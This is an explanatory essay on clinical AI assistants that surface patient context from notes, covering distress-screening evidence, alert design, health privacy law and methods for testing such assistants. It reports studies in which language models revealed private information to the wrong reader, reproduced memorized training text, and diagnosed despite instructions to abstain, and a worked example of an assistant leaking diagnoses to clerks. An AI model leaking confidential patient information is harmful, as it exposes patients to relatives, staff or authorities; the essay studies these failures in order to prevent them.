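A doctor who learns that a patient cannot afford a drug can prescribe a cheaper one, but the right response to a frightened patient is less obvious. Research on cancer care is relevant here because many cancer services screen patients for distress, often by asking them to rate it on a short scale.

Studies of screening for psychosocial needs have mostly found no benefit. The 2019 Cochrane review *Systematic screening and assessment of psychosocial well-being and care needs* covers 26 studies with 7,654 adults. Of the 16 studies that measured distress, 14 found no effect and two found a benefit. Eight of the 20 studies that measured quality of life found some benefit. Three studies reported unfavourable results, such as more unmet needs or less satisfaction with care. The reviewers had very little confidence in the evidence because the studies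 differed widely and many had weaknesses.

Telling clinicians about a patient's context seems to help more when someone then offers the patient care. *Cancer patients' experiences with and opinions on the process* reports that trials with triage, where staff use the results to direct patients to help, found benefits more often than trials that left the response to the clinician.

*Screening for Distress in Lung and Breast Cancer Outpatients* (Carlson, Groff and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that allows a more direct comparison. One group of lung cancer patients only rated their distress. A second completed several questionnaires and had a report summarizing their concerns. A third had the report and could also have a phone call to arrange help. Three months later, about 20% fewer patients in the phone call group were still highly distressed than in the other two groups. The report apparently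 made little difference without the call. But about a quarter of the patients dropped out before the follow-up, which could have distorted the comparison.

Follow-up care does not guarantee success either. Meijer, Roseman and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Screening for Psychological Distress on Patient Outcomes in Cancer*, found that treatment generally reduced distress by a small to moderate amount, but the only eligible trial of screening found no benefit. In that trial, 250 women with newly diagnosed breast cancer all received early support from a social worker. Half were also screened by telephone every month for a year, and a high score led to another call from a social worker. The screened women averaged 6.1 contacts with social workers, compared with 2.4 for the rest, yet the two groups had equal levels of psychological symptoms at the end of the year. This may be because the early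 support had already helped the women who needed it.

A larger trial at Australian cancer helplines also found no benefit. Fradgley, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of structured care versus usual care on service uptake*, compared two ways of responding to distressed callers. All callers rated their distress. Under usual care, staff then used their own judgement. Under structured care, they asked distressed callers four more questions, followed a set scheme for referrals and offered a second call. Structured care did not make callers more likely to take up a referral or less distressed at follow-up. But staff did not follow the new procedure consistently. Usual care also already included screening, so the trial could not test whether knowing about distress is useful.

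These findings don't justify hiding the GP's remark about fear. Screening takes time because every patient must be questioned, whereas the GP has already noticed that this woman is frightened. The trials also measured distress months later, which would not show whether a doctor had explained a biopsy more gently. In the 2019 VA trial, patients who brought the printout rated their clinician's empathy at 44.5 on a scale from 10 to 50, slightly above the control group's 42.7. Still, a chest clinic should not expect showing the remark alone to make her less afraid, and would do better to pair it with something the physician can offer, such as a call from a specialist nurse.

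### What to show, and when to interrupt

A display that waits for the clinician to look at it is easy to miss, but one that frequently interrupts their work leads to alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss alerts without reading them because so many are irrelevant. Patient context could worsen alert fatigue by adding more alerts, but it could also reduce it. *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* (Schuler, Sedlmayr and Henke, 2026) argues that decision support systems contribute to alert fatigue when they ignore context, because they then give inappropriate or redundant warnings.

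The 2022 trial used both kinds of display together, so it cannot show which worked better. Its designers sensibly chose to interrupt doctors when they were about to make a specific mistake and could easily correct it. For example, if a doctor tried to prescribe more drugs for the man with asthma, the doctor would see an alert that the man could not afford his inhaler, with a prompt to confirm or cancel the order. Most other context can go in a box that does not interrupt the doctor.

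It is also unclear whether a display should state a fact or suggest a question. In the 2022 trial, clinicians were far more likely to address a factor if they had discovered it by asking (odds ratio 61.65, 95% confidence interval 21.92 to 173.42). Factors that patients had marked on the questionnaire were not significantly more likely to enter the plan. These results seem to favour suggesting questions, but clinicians who ask about a problem may already intend to deal with it.

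The researchers also sent actors posing as patients to clinicians with and without the display, which provided some evidence for stating facts plainly. The pandemic ended this part of the project after 41 of the planned 80 visits. Clinicians with the display did not ask more questions, but they adapted more of their plans (odds ratio 2.4, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.7), presumably because they had read the relevant fact in the box. A reasonable approach is to state a fact when it is clear and recent, and to suggest a question when the reason is missing or may have changed.

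A quotation with its source and date would help the clinician judge which of these applies. The woman's husband might have moved into a care home since the GP wrote, and a clinician who sees an old date will know to check. These trials did not test quotations or dates, but both take little effort to add and make errors easier to catch.

The trials also did not vary the number of items to find out when clinicians stop reading. Patients in the 2022 trial had an average of 3.9 red flags per visit, so a doctor who saw 20 patients a day could face nearly 80. Two or three lines per patient, with a link to the rest, seems a sensible starting limit. The assistant should choose the lines that could change a decision at this visit and leave out sensitive details that nobody at the visit can act on.

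### Two displays for the woman with the nodule

A chest clinic could show the GP's letter in a passive panel, which appears once the physician has recorded a first reading of the scan:

> From the GP's referral letter, 16 November 2026
>
> "She has not slept for three weeks and is frightened because her brother died of lung cancer."
>
> "She cares alone for her husband, who has dementia."
>
> Open full letter | Request a call from the specialist nurse

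Alternatively, it could use a prompt that appears only if the physician starts to order a biopsy:

> Before you book this biopsy
>
> The GP wrote on 16 November 2026: "She cares alone for her husband, who has dementia."
>
> Who could stay with him that day, and which dates would suit her?
>
> Discussed | Ask the booking team to call her | Not needed

The panel gives a fuller picture and leaves the physician to interpret it. It takes seconds to read, but a busy physician could ignore it, as many clinicians apparently ignored the printout in the VA trial. The prompt is harder to miss and leads directly to a change in the plan. It appears only if the physician orders a biopsy rather than another scan, so it causes few needless interruptions. But it leaves out her sleeplessness and fear, which the physician should see even without a biopsy order.

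The clinic could use the panel for every patient and reserve the prompt for circumstances that could prevent them from attending or recovering safely. Both versions omit the phrase "a rather anxious lady", which the physician can still find in the full letter. The panel could also suggest asking what is keeping her awake.

Even a well-timed prompt will sometimes be unnecessary. The woman may reply that a neighbour has already agreed to sit with her husband, and the physician can then select "Discussed" and book the biopsy.

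## Privacy: who may see what a note reveals

When the physician selects "Discussed", the hospital's software may store that click along with the GP's sentence about the husband's dementia, which the woman mentioned in a private appointment. Her hospital record would then contain this information twice, in a letter that few people will open and in a booking form that staff open for other reasons. More people are likely to learn about the dementia, even though nobody has gained permission to read anything new.

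### What changes when an assistant surfaces a sentence

The length of a medical record gives patients some privacy, because a surgeon in a hurry rarely reads a GP's letter from three years ago, even with full permission. An assistant removes that protection when it shows a sentence from the letter where staff are already looking. If the software saves its summary as a new document, the sentence also lasts longer, and a correction to the original letter may never reach the copy.

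Extracting information from a note also makes it easier to reuse. Once an assistant has turned the GP's sentence into a label such as "sole carer", the hospital can sort patients by that label, send it to other organizations or train a model on it. Without the label, someone would have to find those patients by reading old letters, and few hospitals would have paid for that.

Inferring something a note does not say raises a privacy problem beyond those raised by repeating the note. If an assistant displays "possible anxiety disorder" or "likely to miss appointments", it makes a claim that no clinician has made and the patient has never heard. A physician who doubts a quotation can call the note's author, but nobody can explain the basis for an inference unless the assistant shows its evidence. It is therefore sensible to mark inferences as such, show them only to a clinician who can check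 them, and keep them out of the record until that clinician confirms them.

### The US standard and its exception for treatment

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US privacy law for health care, covers most hospitals, doctors and insurers. Under its minimum-necessary standard, they must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only as much health information as their purpose requires. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) lists the exceptions, including "Disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment". A GP can therefore send the chest clinic the whole letter. The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the law, confirms in its answers to common questions that a provider may pass on a complete record for treatment, including parts that another provider wrote.

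The treatment exception covers only disclosures and requests. HIPAA treats sending information outside an organization as a disclosure and sharing it inside as a use, so the exception doesn't apply when the hospital shows the letter to its own staff. According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, the hospital must identify which staff need access, to which types of information and under what conditions. It may let everyone involved in treatment open the entire record as needed, but it must state this explicitly in its policy and justify it. The chest physician can see the whole letter under such a policy. The booking clerk needs to know that the woman must choose her own date, but probably not that her husband has dementia.

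An outside software company is not a health care provider, so the exception does not obviously cover what a hospital sends to its AI vendor. The hospital should be able to explain why the assistant needs twenty years of notes. For a puzzling diagnosis, it can reasonably answer that nobody knows in advance which old sentence will matter, but that answer is much weaker if the task is to book a scan.

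### Psychotherapy and substance-use notes

HIPAA protects psychotherapy notes more strongly than other notes, and most uses of them require the patient's written authorization. However, few notes about a patient's emotions qualify. The definition, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, covers only notes that a mental health professional writes about the conversation in a counselling session and keeps separate from the rest of the record. It excludes medication, test results, and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms or progress. Neither the GP's remark about fear nor a psychologist's remark in an ordinary progress note has special protection. If a hospital copied the separate notes into an assistant's search index, it would undermine the separation that their protection depends on.

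A separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, covers substance-use records from federally assisted programmes that treat addiction. HHS relaxed it in 2024, and civil enforcement of the revised version began on 16 February 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Patients can now sign a single consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. The Network for Public Health Law's *Understanding and Implementing the Updates to 42 CFR Part 2* (2025) explains that the consent may describe the recipients as broadly as "my treating providers" and need not have an expiry date. Its earlier *Summary of 42 CFR Part 2* (2024) notes that a hospital receiving records under this consent does not have to store them separately.

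An assistant could therefore show a knee surgeon a sentence from an addiction clinic years after the patient signed the form. But without the patient's consent or a court order, nobody may use the records against the patient in civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceedings. Counselling notes from these programmes also require a separate written consent, as Healio's *What providers should know about changes to substance use confidentiality regulations* (2024) describes.

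The source of a sentence can determine which privacy rules apply to it. According to guidance from the State of Vermont (2024), Part 2 protection follows a record when a programme sends it to another provider, but does not cover a diagnosis from primary care or an emergency department that has no connection to a programme. One chart could contain "drinks a bottle of vodka a day" twice, with the stricter rules applying to only one copy. If an assistant merges the two into "history of alcohol misuse", the hospital can no longer tell which rules apply. Keeping the source beside each item would prevent this, and it also helps clinicians judge the item's reliability.

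### The patient's right to read the notes

HIPAA lets patients see and copy the records that a provider uses to make decisions about them, with exceptions such as psychotherapy notes. The minimum-necessary standard does not apply to disclosures to the patient, so a hospital cannot cite it to withhold parts of the record. The hospital may refuse access if a licensed professional judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, but not because a note might upset the patient. Rules under the 21st Century Cures Act also restrict practices that delay access to electronic records, and many hospitals now post notes online soon after the clinician signs them.

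An article on JD Supra points out that Part 2 gives patients no explicit right to read their substance-use records. Patients do have that right under HIPAA if it covers the programme treating them. The woman with the nodule could ask for the GP's letter and find herself described as "a rather anxious lady". If the hospital stored the assistant's summary and used it in her care, she could read that too.

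### Health data in the European Union

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the processing of data concerning health unless an exception applies. One exception permits processing that is necessary for "medical diagnosis, the provision of health or social care or treatment", under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy. Explicit consent is a separate exception, so a hospital does not normally need it to show the physician a referral letter.

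Inferences can be sensitive data. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, such as a partner's name that indicates someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, "possible anxiety disorder" would be health data as soon as an assistant linked it to the woman, even if the inference was wrong. A note that a man sleeps in his car is less clearly health data by itself, but it may become health data when a doctor records it to explain his illness.

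Article 5 adds purpose limitation, which requires organizations to collect data for specified purposes and not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Using the GP's sentence to plan the biopsy fits the purpose of the letter. Using it to predict that the woman will miss her appointment, and then double-booking her slot, would be much harder to justify. She disclosed a difficulty so that her doctors could help with it, and the hospital would be using it to make her care worse.

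These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states announced their position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they want a new article allowing companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. The Council would also keep the present definition of personal data and add safeguards for sensitive data in AI training, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White). None of this is law yet, so hospitals must still follow the existing text. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council.

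### Whether reading fear from a letter is emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but its definition does not appear to cover an assistant that reports a patient's fear from a free-text note. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines emotion recognition systems as AI systems for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of a face.

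Fear is an emotion under the Commission's guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields notes. But an assistant that reads "She is frightened" in a GP's note is not an emotion recognition system, because the GP's typed sentence is not biometric data. The same is true if the GP writes only that the patient asked three times whether the needle could spread the cancer, and the assistant infers that she is afraid.

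Small changes in the input can lead to a different answer:

| What the system analyses | What it reports | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The GP's letter | She is frightened | No |
| A transcript of the appointment | She is frightened | Probably not, if it uses only the words |
| The pitch and volume of her voice | She is frightened | Yes |
| Her heart rate from a smartwatch | She is anxious | Yes |
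| Her eyelids on a camera | She is exhausted | No, because fatigue is a physical state |

The rows on voice and heart rate follow examples in the European Commission's *Biometrics*, which describes a call-centre system and a watch that monitors mood. The exclusion of fatigue comes from ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*.

The Act bans inferring emotions from biometric data only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. The guidelines expressly place inference from written text outside the ban. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word. Emotion recognition elsewhere counts as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the requirements that follow from this. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products,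 according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. An assistant that reads only text may still be high-risk for other reasons, such as being part of a medical device.

AI scribes are the difficult case because they record voices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions. A scribe that analysed the woman's tone of voice would also pick up the doctor's, and the consulting room is the doctor's workplace. In a similar example about customers, the guidelines advise making sure the system does not track employees.

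The Act therefore regulates inferring an emotion from a patient's voice differently from inferring the same emotion from text. This makes some sense, since she cannot easily control her voice but can decide what to tell her GP. The Act protects her less when an assistant infers an emotion from what someone else wrote about her, and she then has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Partner violence in a record the partner can open

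Suppose a woman tells an emergency doctor that her husband broke her wrist, and the doctor records this in a note. The next clinician who treats her for an injury should know this, or that clinician may believe the husband when he says she fell, and send her home with him. But the husband knows the password to her online record, so he could read about the disclosure if an assistant includes it in a plain-language summary for patients.

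HIPAA permits a provider to refuse to recognize someone as a patient's representative if it reasonably believes that this person has abused her. This does not protect the patient if the abuser logs in as her. The physical safety exception might justify withholding the note from the online record, but she has a right to read her own notes and may need them as evidence. The clinician should ask her in private what the record should show and how the hospital can contact her safely.

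The assistant can then show the disclosure to treating clinicians and leave it out of summaries, letters and appointment reminders. It should not display the disclosure automatically when a clinician opens the record, because the patient's husband may be sitting beside her. A discreet notice that the clinician should see her alone would be safer. If the assistant only suspects violence from a pattern of injuries, it should suggest a private conversation and write nothing in the record, since a false suspicion could also put her in danger.

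### A teenager's confidential disclosure

A 16-year-old girl arrives at a hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath. Months earlier, she told her doctor in confidence that she had started taking the contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of a blood clot in the lung. Her mother has access to her online record.

An assistant that excluded reproductive health information would keep the patient's use of the contraceptive pill private but hide a clue to a dangerous clot. The assistant should consider the pill in its diagnosis and show it to the physician. The privacy risk comes later, if the assistant writes "clot suspected because she takes the contraceptive pill" in the discharge summary. That explanation helps a clinician check the assistant's reasoning, but it can also reveal her secret to everyone else who reads the summary.

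Parents can usually see a child's record under HIPAA. When a minor lawfully consents to a type of care on her own, HIPAA largely leaves the parent's access to state law, so what the record should show a parent may differ by state. The hospital could keep the explanation in a part of the record the mother cannot open and give the girl a separate, confidential summary. It would also have to check the medication list, the appointment title and the bill, any of which could reveal the same thing.

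### A relative who never consented

The woman's husband probably doesn't know that the chest clinic knows about his dementia. Under the GDPR, his diagnosis is his health data even though it is in her referral letter. The clinic can make a good case for using it to arrange her care, but a much weaker one for letting the assistant copy it into his own record, where his doctors might take one sentence from her letter as established fact.

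Clinic staff can often do without the diagnosis. A clerk who reads "sole carer for someone who cannot be left alone" knows to offer a choice of dates. The physician may need the diagnosis as well, because sitting with a man who has dementia takes different skills from sitting with a man who has a broken leg. Her brother's cancer cannot be described so generally, because the type of cancer and his relationship to her both affect the assessment of her risk.

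Information in a note can also come from relatives. If the woman's sister had told the GP in confidence that the woman was drinking heavily, the clinic might need to know that before sedating her. But a patient-facing summary that began "Her sister reports" could damage their relationship. HIPAA lets a provider withhold information from a patient if someone other than a health care provider gave it under a promise of confidentiality and sharing it would probably reveal the source. An assistant can apply that rule only if the GP recorded the promise.

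### Immigration status

A note might record that a man misses appointments because he is afraid of deportation. This is a contextual factor in Weiner's sense, and a clinic that knows about it can offer him a telephone consultation. The same information could do him great harm if it left the clinic.

The risk is real. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that, according to court filings, officials at Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, improperly shared data about millions of people with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The agency then passed the data to Palantir, an analytics company. A federal judge had limited the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, but according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, he was unsure how his order should apply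 to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation. He told 22 states and the administration to agree on its scope.

The case shows that a hospital cannot promise a patient that information given for health care will stay within the health system, though it concerns insurance data and does not show that immigration officers read clinical notes. A clinician can avoid much of the danger by writing "prefers telephone appointments" and leaving out the reason. The next clinician loses little necessary information, as long as the note separately records any relevant medical facts, such as time spent in a country where tuberculosis is common.

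An assistant could undo that care by inferring that the man is undocumented from a request for an interpreter, a missing insurance number and two missed appointments. The guess would often be wrong and no clinical task requires it, so this is one of the few inferences a hospital should forbid outright.

### What patients want recorded and shared

Patients accept questions about their social needs more readily than they accept a permanent record of the answers. *Part I: A Quantitative Study of Social Risk Screening Acceptability in Patients and Caregivers* (De Marchis, Hessler and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 969 adult patients and caregivers of children at primary care clinics and emergency departments in nine US states. Of these, 79% considered screening for social risks appropriate, but only 65% were comfortable with having the results in the electronic record. People who had experienced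 discrimination in health care were less likely to consider screening appropriate, and they may have the most reason to fear harm from a judgemental note.

Preferences also depend on who will read the record. In *Patient Preferences in Controlling Access to Their Electronic Health Records*, Peter Schwartz, Caine and colleagues (2015) let 105 primary care patients in Indiana decide which staff could see their information. Sixty (57%) restricted nobody, and the other 45 limited at least one person's access. Real choices are better evidence than survey answers, though the sample came from a single clinic.

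Neither study covered an AI system that finds an old sentence in a note and shows it to someone new. They also cover little about fear or grief, which patients may consider more private than a transport problem, or may badly want their doctor to know about. Patients may also be happy for a clinic to know about a need without wanting it to act, like many of the families in the study that Garg and colleagues cited.

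### Leaks from the prompt and from training

An assistant can expose confidential information in two ways. Usually, the software places the patient's notes in the model's prompt, and the model may repeat something from them to the wrong reader. A model can memorize notes only if a developer trains it on them, and it may then reproduce parts of them for someone with no connection to the patient.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models keep information from the wrong reader, using scenarios based on Nissenbaum's theory. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the situations where people would not have, and ChatGPT in 57%. Those models are now very old and the scenarios were not medical records, so the percentages do not describe current assistants. But the girl's discharge summary requires the same skill, since the model must use a fact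 for one reader and conceal it from another. A hospital would be safer if the software that writes for patients and their families never received the secret.

Language models trained on general text are known to memorize and reveal personal details. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some passages contained names and telephone numbers, and some had appeared in only one training document.

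Results for clinical notes were more reassuring, at least for an older type of model. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, a small Google model, on intensive care notes and then tried to recover patients' names together with their conditions. Simple methods recovered nothing meaningful, though the researchers warned that stronger attacks might. The result may not carry over to today's assistants, because their models write whole passages, whereas BERT mainly fills in missing words.

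Removing names before training protects patient context less well than it protects laboratory results. Thousands of people have a potassium level of 4.1, but a woman whose brother died of lung cancer and who cares alone for a husband with dementia may be recognizable to anyone in her village.

### What each safeguard costs

Hospitals can combine several safeguards, and most of them protect privacy by hiding something that a clinician might have used.

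| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it does not prevent | Context that clinicians may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display by role | The clerk reading about the dementia | Misuse by someone whose role allows access | Facts that turn out to matter to a role the hospital excluded |
| Asking the patient first | Surprise, and unwanted sharing | Pressure to agree | Everything about patients whom nobody asked |
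| Excluding categories | Most displays of the chosen subjects | Mentions that the filter fails to recognize | The pill in the girl with chest pain |
| Processing on the hospital's own computers | An outside company receiving the notes | Staff or relatives seeing too much | Whatever a smaller model fails to find |
| Access logs | Some snooping, because staff know that others may check | The first misuse, or a partner with the password | Almost none |

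Limiting what staff see by role is least likely to hide something they need when a job's needs are predictable, as a booking clerk's are. It works less well for physicians. Hiding social information from the physician investigating the homeless man's weight loss, for example, would have made an unnecessary colonoscopy more likely. Physicians could instead see a notice that information is hidden and open that information after giving a reason, but the notice itself may reveal too much to a relative looking at the screen.

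Asking the patient's permission is easiest when the GP writes the letter. The GP can ask, "Shall I tell the clinic that you look after your husband?" and add the answer in a few seconds. The law does not generally require permission to share information for treatment, and if a hospital treated silence as refusal, it would lose context from every letter whose writer had not asked. A better default is to show the treating clinician ordinary practical facts and to ask the patient before showing sensitive ones.

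Excluding categories is riskier than it appears, because the software must recognize a confidential sentence before it can hide it. In the Boston extraction test, o4-mini missed 12% of the labels. If a filter also missed 12% of confidential sentences, and a record mentioned the same secret in five places, the chance that at least one would get through is:

1 − 0.88⁵ = 0.47

This assumes the filter's errors are independent, which they probably are not, and a filter built for the purpose might do better. Still, clinicians copy text from one note to the next, so a secret may easily appear five times. Hiding a whole document from the assistant is more reliable than hiding individual sentences, but it removes more context.

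Processing the notes on the hospital's own computers, as the European university hospital with the chat assistant does, keeps them from an outside company but does not change who sees the screen.

Logging doesn't hide context from clinicians, but the logs need more detail than most record systems were designed to capture. An entry showing that the assistant opened the woman's record is of little use, because the assistant opens every record. The log needs to record which sentence the assistant displayed, to whom and for what task. The hospital could then tell her that the booking clerk saw only a request to offer her a choice of dates.

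## How to test an assistant's handling of patient context

A log of this kind records what an assistant displayed, but to judge whether it displayed the right things, a hospital has to compare the output with a reference answer. It needs more than one score. A stability test checks whether a frightened tone or a disparaging phrase changes the output, so an assistant that ignored every remark about a patient's life would pass while showing the physician none of that context. Recall alone is not enough either, because an assistant could score perfectly by copying out the whole letter, which would be no more useful to the physician than the original.

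In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off when they gave nine models psychiatric notes from a Romanian hospital. Psychiatrists had already decided which notes contained enough information for a diagnosis. Even when told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases the psychiatrists thought could not be diagnosed. Prompts that made the models more cautious also made them withhold diagnoses they could have given. Presacan and colleagues could see this trade-off because they counted the two errors separately.

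### Six measures

Before the test, clinicians mark the remarks in each letter that the assistant should surface. These are the reference factors. The testers can then calculate six rates:

- Recall = reference factors surfaced / all reference factors
- Precision = reference factors surfaced / all items surfaced
- Faithfulness = surfaced statements that the letter supports / all surfaced statements
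- Unwarranted change rate = recommendations that changed / comparisons in which they should have stayed the same
- Warranted change rate = recommendations that changed in the right way / comparisons in which they should have changed
- Disclosure error rate = messages that told a reader something that reader should not see / all messages

Precision and faithfulness are easy to confuse. If the assistant correctly reports that a woman spent the summer in Spain, the statement is faithful but probably irrelevant, so it lowers only precision. If the assistant invents a daughter who helps her at home, that statement lowers both precision and faithfulness.

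Tests need to check whether a model's changes of diagnosis are appropriate, because a model can change its answer often and badly. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports that when researchers added context, ChatGPT changed its diagnosis in 77.8% of cases and Gemini in 55.6%. Physicians judged 55.6% of ChatGPT's changes appropriate, and 66.7% of Gemini's. Both models are now old, but a raw count of changes would mislead testers about newer ones too.

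A model's response can also mention a patient's circumstances without the plan reflecting them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) added statements of patients' preferences to two case descriptions, such as a wish for quality of life over length of life. Every response from the four models acknowledged the preferences. But when the models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, the ratings moved on average by only 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift, and the share of shifts in the expected direction ranged from 62.5% to 100%. The study used only two cases, relied on the models' self-ratings, and had no established standard for how large the shifts should have been. Still, testers should score the plan itself and give no credit for a sentence such as "taking her caring role into account".

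Testers should also give separate scores for the assistant's estimate of disease risk, its judgment of urgency and its practical plan. Otherwise an assistant could earn credit for responding to the woman's caring role by lowering its estimate of her cancer risk.

### A worked example with 200 letters

Suppose a hospital tests two assistants on 200 invented referral letters, each in four versions. The plain version contains the medical facts and a few incidental remarks. The other three add something to it:

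| Version | Example of what it adds | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant context | "She cares alone for her husband, who has dementia" | The assistant surfaces it and adapts the practical plan |
| Emotional tone | "Thank you so much for seeing this poor lady" | The recommendation stays the same |
| Judgemental wording | "She is a rather anxious lady" | The recommendation stays the same |

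For each letter with relevant context, the assistant also writes a message to the booking clerk. The message should mention any practical need but not the diagnosis behind it.

Assistant A says little, and Assistant B repeats nearly everything. These are their invented results:

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 28/200 = 14% | 196/200 = 98% |
| Precision | 28/30 = 93% | 196/1,000 = 20% |
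| Faithfulness | 30/30 = 100% | 930/1,000 = 93% |
| Unwarranted change, emotional tone | 4/200 = 2% | 50/200 = 25% |
| Unwarranted change, judgemental wording | 4/200 = 2% | 90/200 = 45% |
| Warranted change | 20/200 = 10% | 170/200 = 85% |
| Disclosure errors | 0/200 = 0% | 60/200 = 30% |

If both assistants gave the right recommendation for every plain letter, their overall accuracy would be almost the same:

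- Assistant A = (200 + 20 + 196 + 196) / 800 = 77%
- Assistant B = (200 + 170 + 150 + 110) / 800 = 79%

A hospital that looked only at this figure might choose B because it scores two points higher, but its clerks would then read confidential information in three out of ten messages.

Neither assistant is fit for use, but B may be easier to repair. The hospital could keep the letter's remarks out of the part that estimates disease, limit the number of items on the screen, and have separate software write to the clerk from a short list of practical needs. With A, the physician cannot tell which letters contained something A left out. A hospital should therefore set a minimum standard for each measure rather than average the scores.

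The testers should also run each plain letter twice to see how often the recommendation changes by chance. If the second run changed 2% of the recommendations, chance could explain all of A's unwarranted changes but very few of B's.

Assistant A made no disclosure errors in 200 attempts, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 divided by 200). At that rate, a service with 16,000 referrals a year, like the gastroenterology service in Lothian, could make 240 such errors annually. Testing for rare but serious errors takes far more messages, preferably ones built around difficult cases such as partner violence.

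It is more practical to start with a plain letter and add to it, because deleting facts from an existing note often fails. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built test cases by deleting facts from clinical notes. Only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

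### Where the reference answers come from

A panel of clinicians usually supplies the reference answers, and its members will disagree. In the tone study by Gourabathina and colleagues, a different panel of three physicians read each version of a case. This keeps physicians from recalling their answer to one version when they judge the other, but the two versions can then get different answers simply because different people read them.

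A rough calculation shows how often. Suppose each physician has a 90% chance of choosing the answer that most physicians would choose, independently of the others. A majority of three then chooses it 97% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Two separate panels would reach the same answer in about 95% of cases (0.972² + 0.028²). So in about one case in 20, the physicians' decision would appear to change even if the new wording had no effect on any physician.

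In their second analysis, Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases where the physicians' majority decision did not change. This is a sensible filter, but the researchers acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two versions are clinically equivalent. If support for a decision drops from all three physicians to two, the case still counts as stable, although one physician may have found the new wording important. Testers could publish the votes as well as the majority decision, and report results separately for unanimous cases.

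High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about the cases that matter most. In the study by Presacan and colleagues, two psychiatrists agreed in 90.4% of 1,048 cases on whether a note contained enough information for a diagnosis. Both thought 81% of the notes sufficient and about 9% insufficient, and a third psychiatrist settled the remaining 10%, on which they disagreed. So when at least one of the first two thought a note insufficient, the other disagreed about half the time. Similarly, if few referral letters contain a remark that should change the plan, a panel could agree on 90% of letters and still disagree about most of the remarks.

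The panel should base its answers on the same text that the assistant receives. Presacan and colleagues had their psychiatrists make a new diagnosis for every case from the anonymized notes, partly because the hospital's own doctors had met the patients and might have known things that weren't in the notes. A chest physician who remembers the woman with the nodule would be a poor judge of what information is in her letter.

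Judgemental wording needs a different procedure because it can influence the panel too. One group of clinicians could choose a plan after reading only the plain version of the note, while a second group checks that the judgemental version adds no medical facts. Patients should help clinicians decide what counts as a disclosure error. Clinicians can say what a booking clerk needs to know, but patients know better what they would mind the clerk reading.

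### Using a model to score the output

Marking 1,600 outputs by hand takes a long time, so many testers use another LLM as the judge. This needs care, because LLM judges can miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of LLM judge on 500 pairs of clinical notes, each consisting of a sound note and a copy with one error. Guessing would give the flawed note the lower score half the time. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted.

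This weakness matters because omissions are common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. They also cite a study in which physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so the weakness seems to be specific to models. Rewording the judge's instructions or combining several votes did not fix it.

Listing the facts established in the consultation and checking the note for each one helped. A question such as "Does the summary say that she cares alone for her husband?" gives the judge a specific fact to look for, which "Is anything missing?" does not. One version of this method found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. Another found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, and neither worked when the note repeated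 the missing fact under another heading. The judge's task in the 200-letter test would be easier because the clinicians have already listed the reference factors.

Fox and colleagues also graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two models that graded facts without guidance agreed little more often than chance would predict (kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa rose to 0.66, although the two comparisons used different models and facts. A similar rubric for patient context could penalize an assistant more for losing the patient's caring role than for losing her occupation. The rubric would have to include the reason for referral, since her occupation could be critical if she had worked with asbestos.

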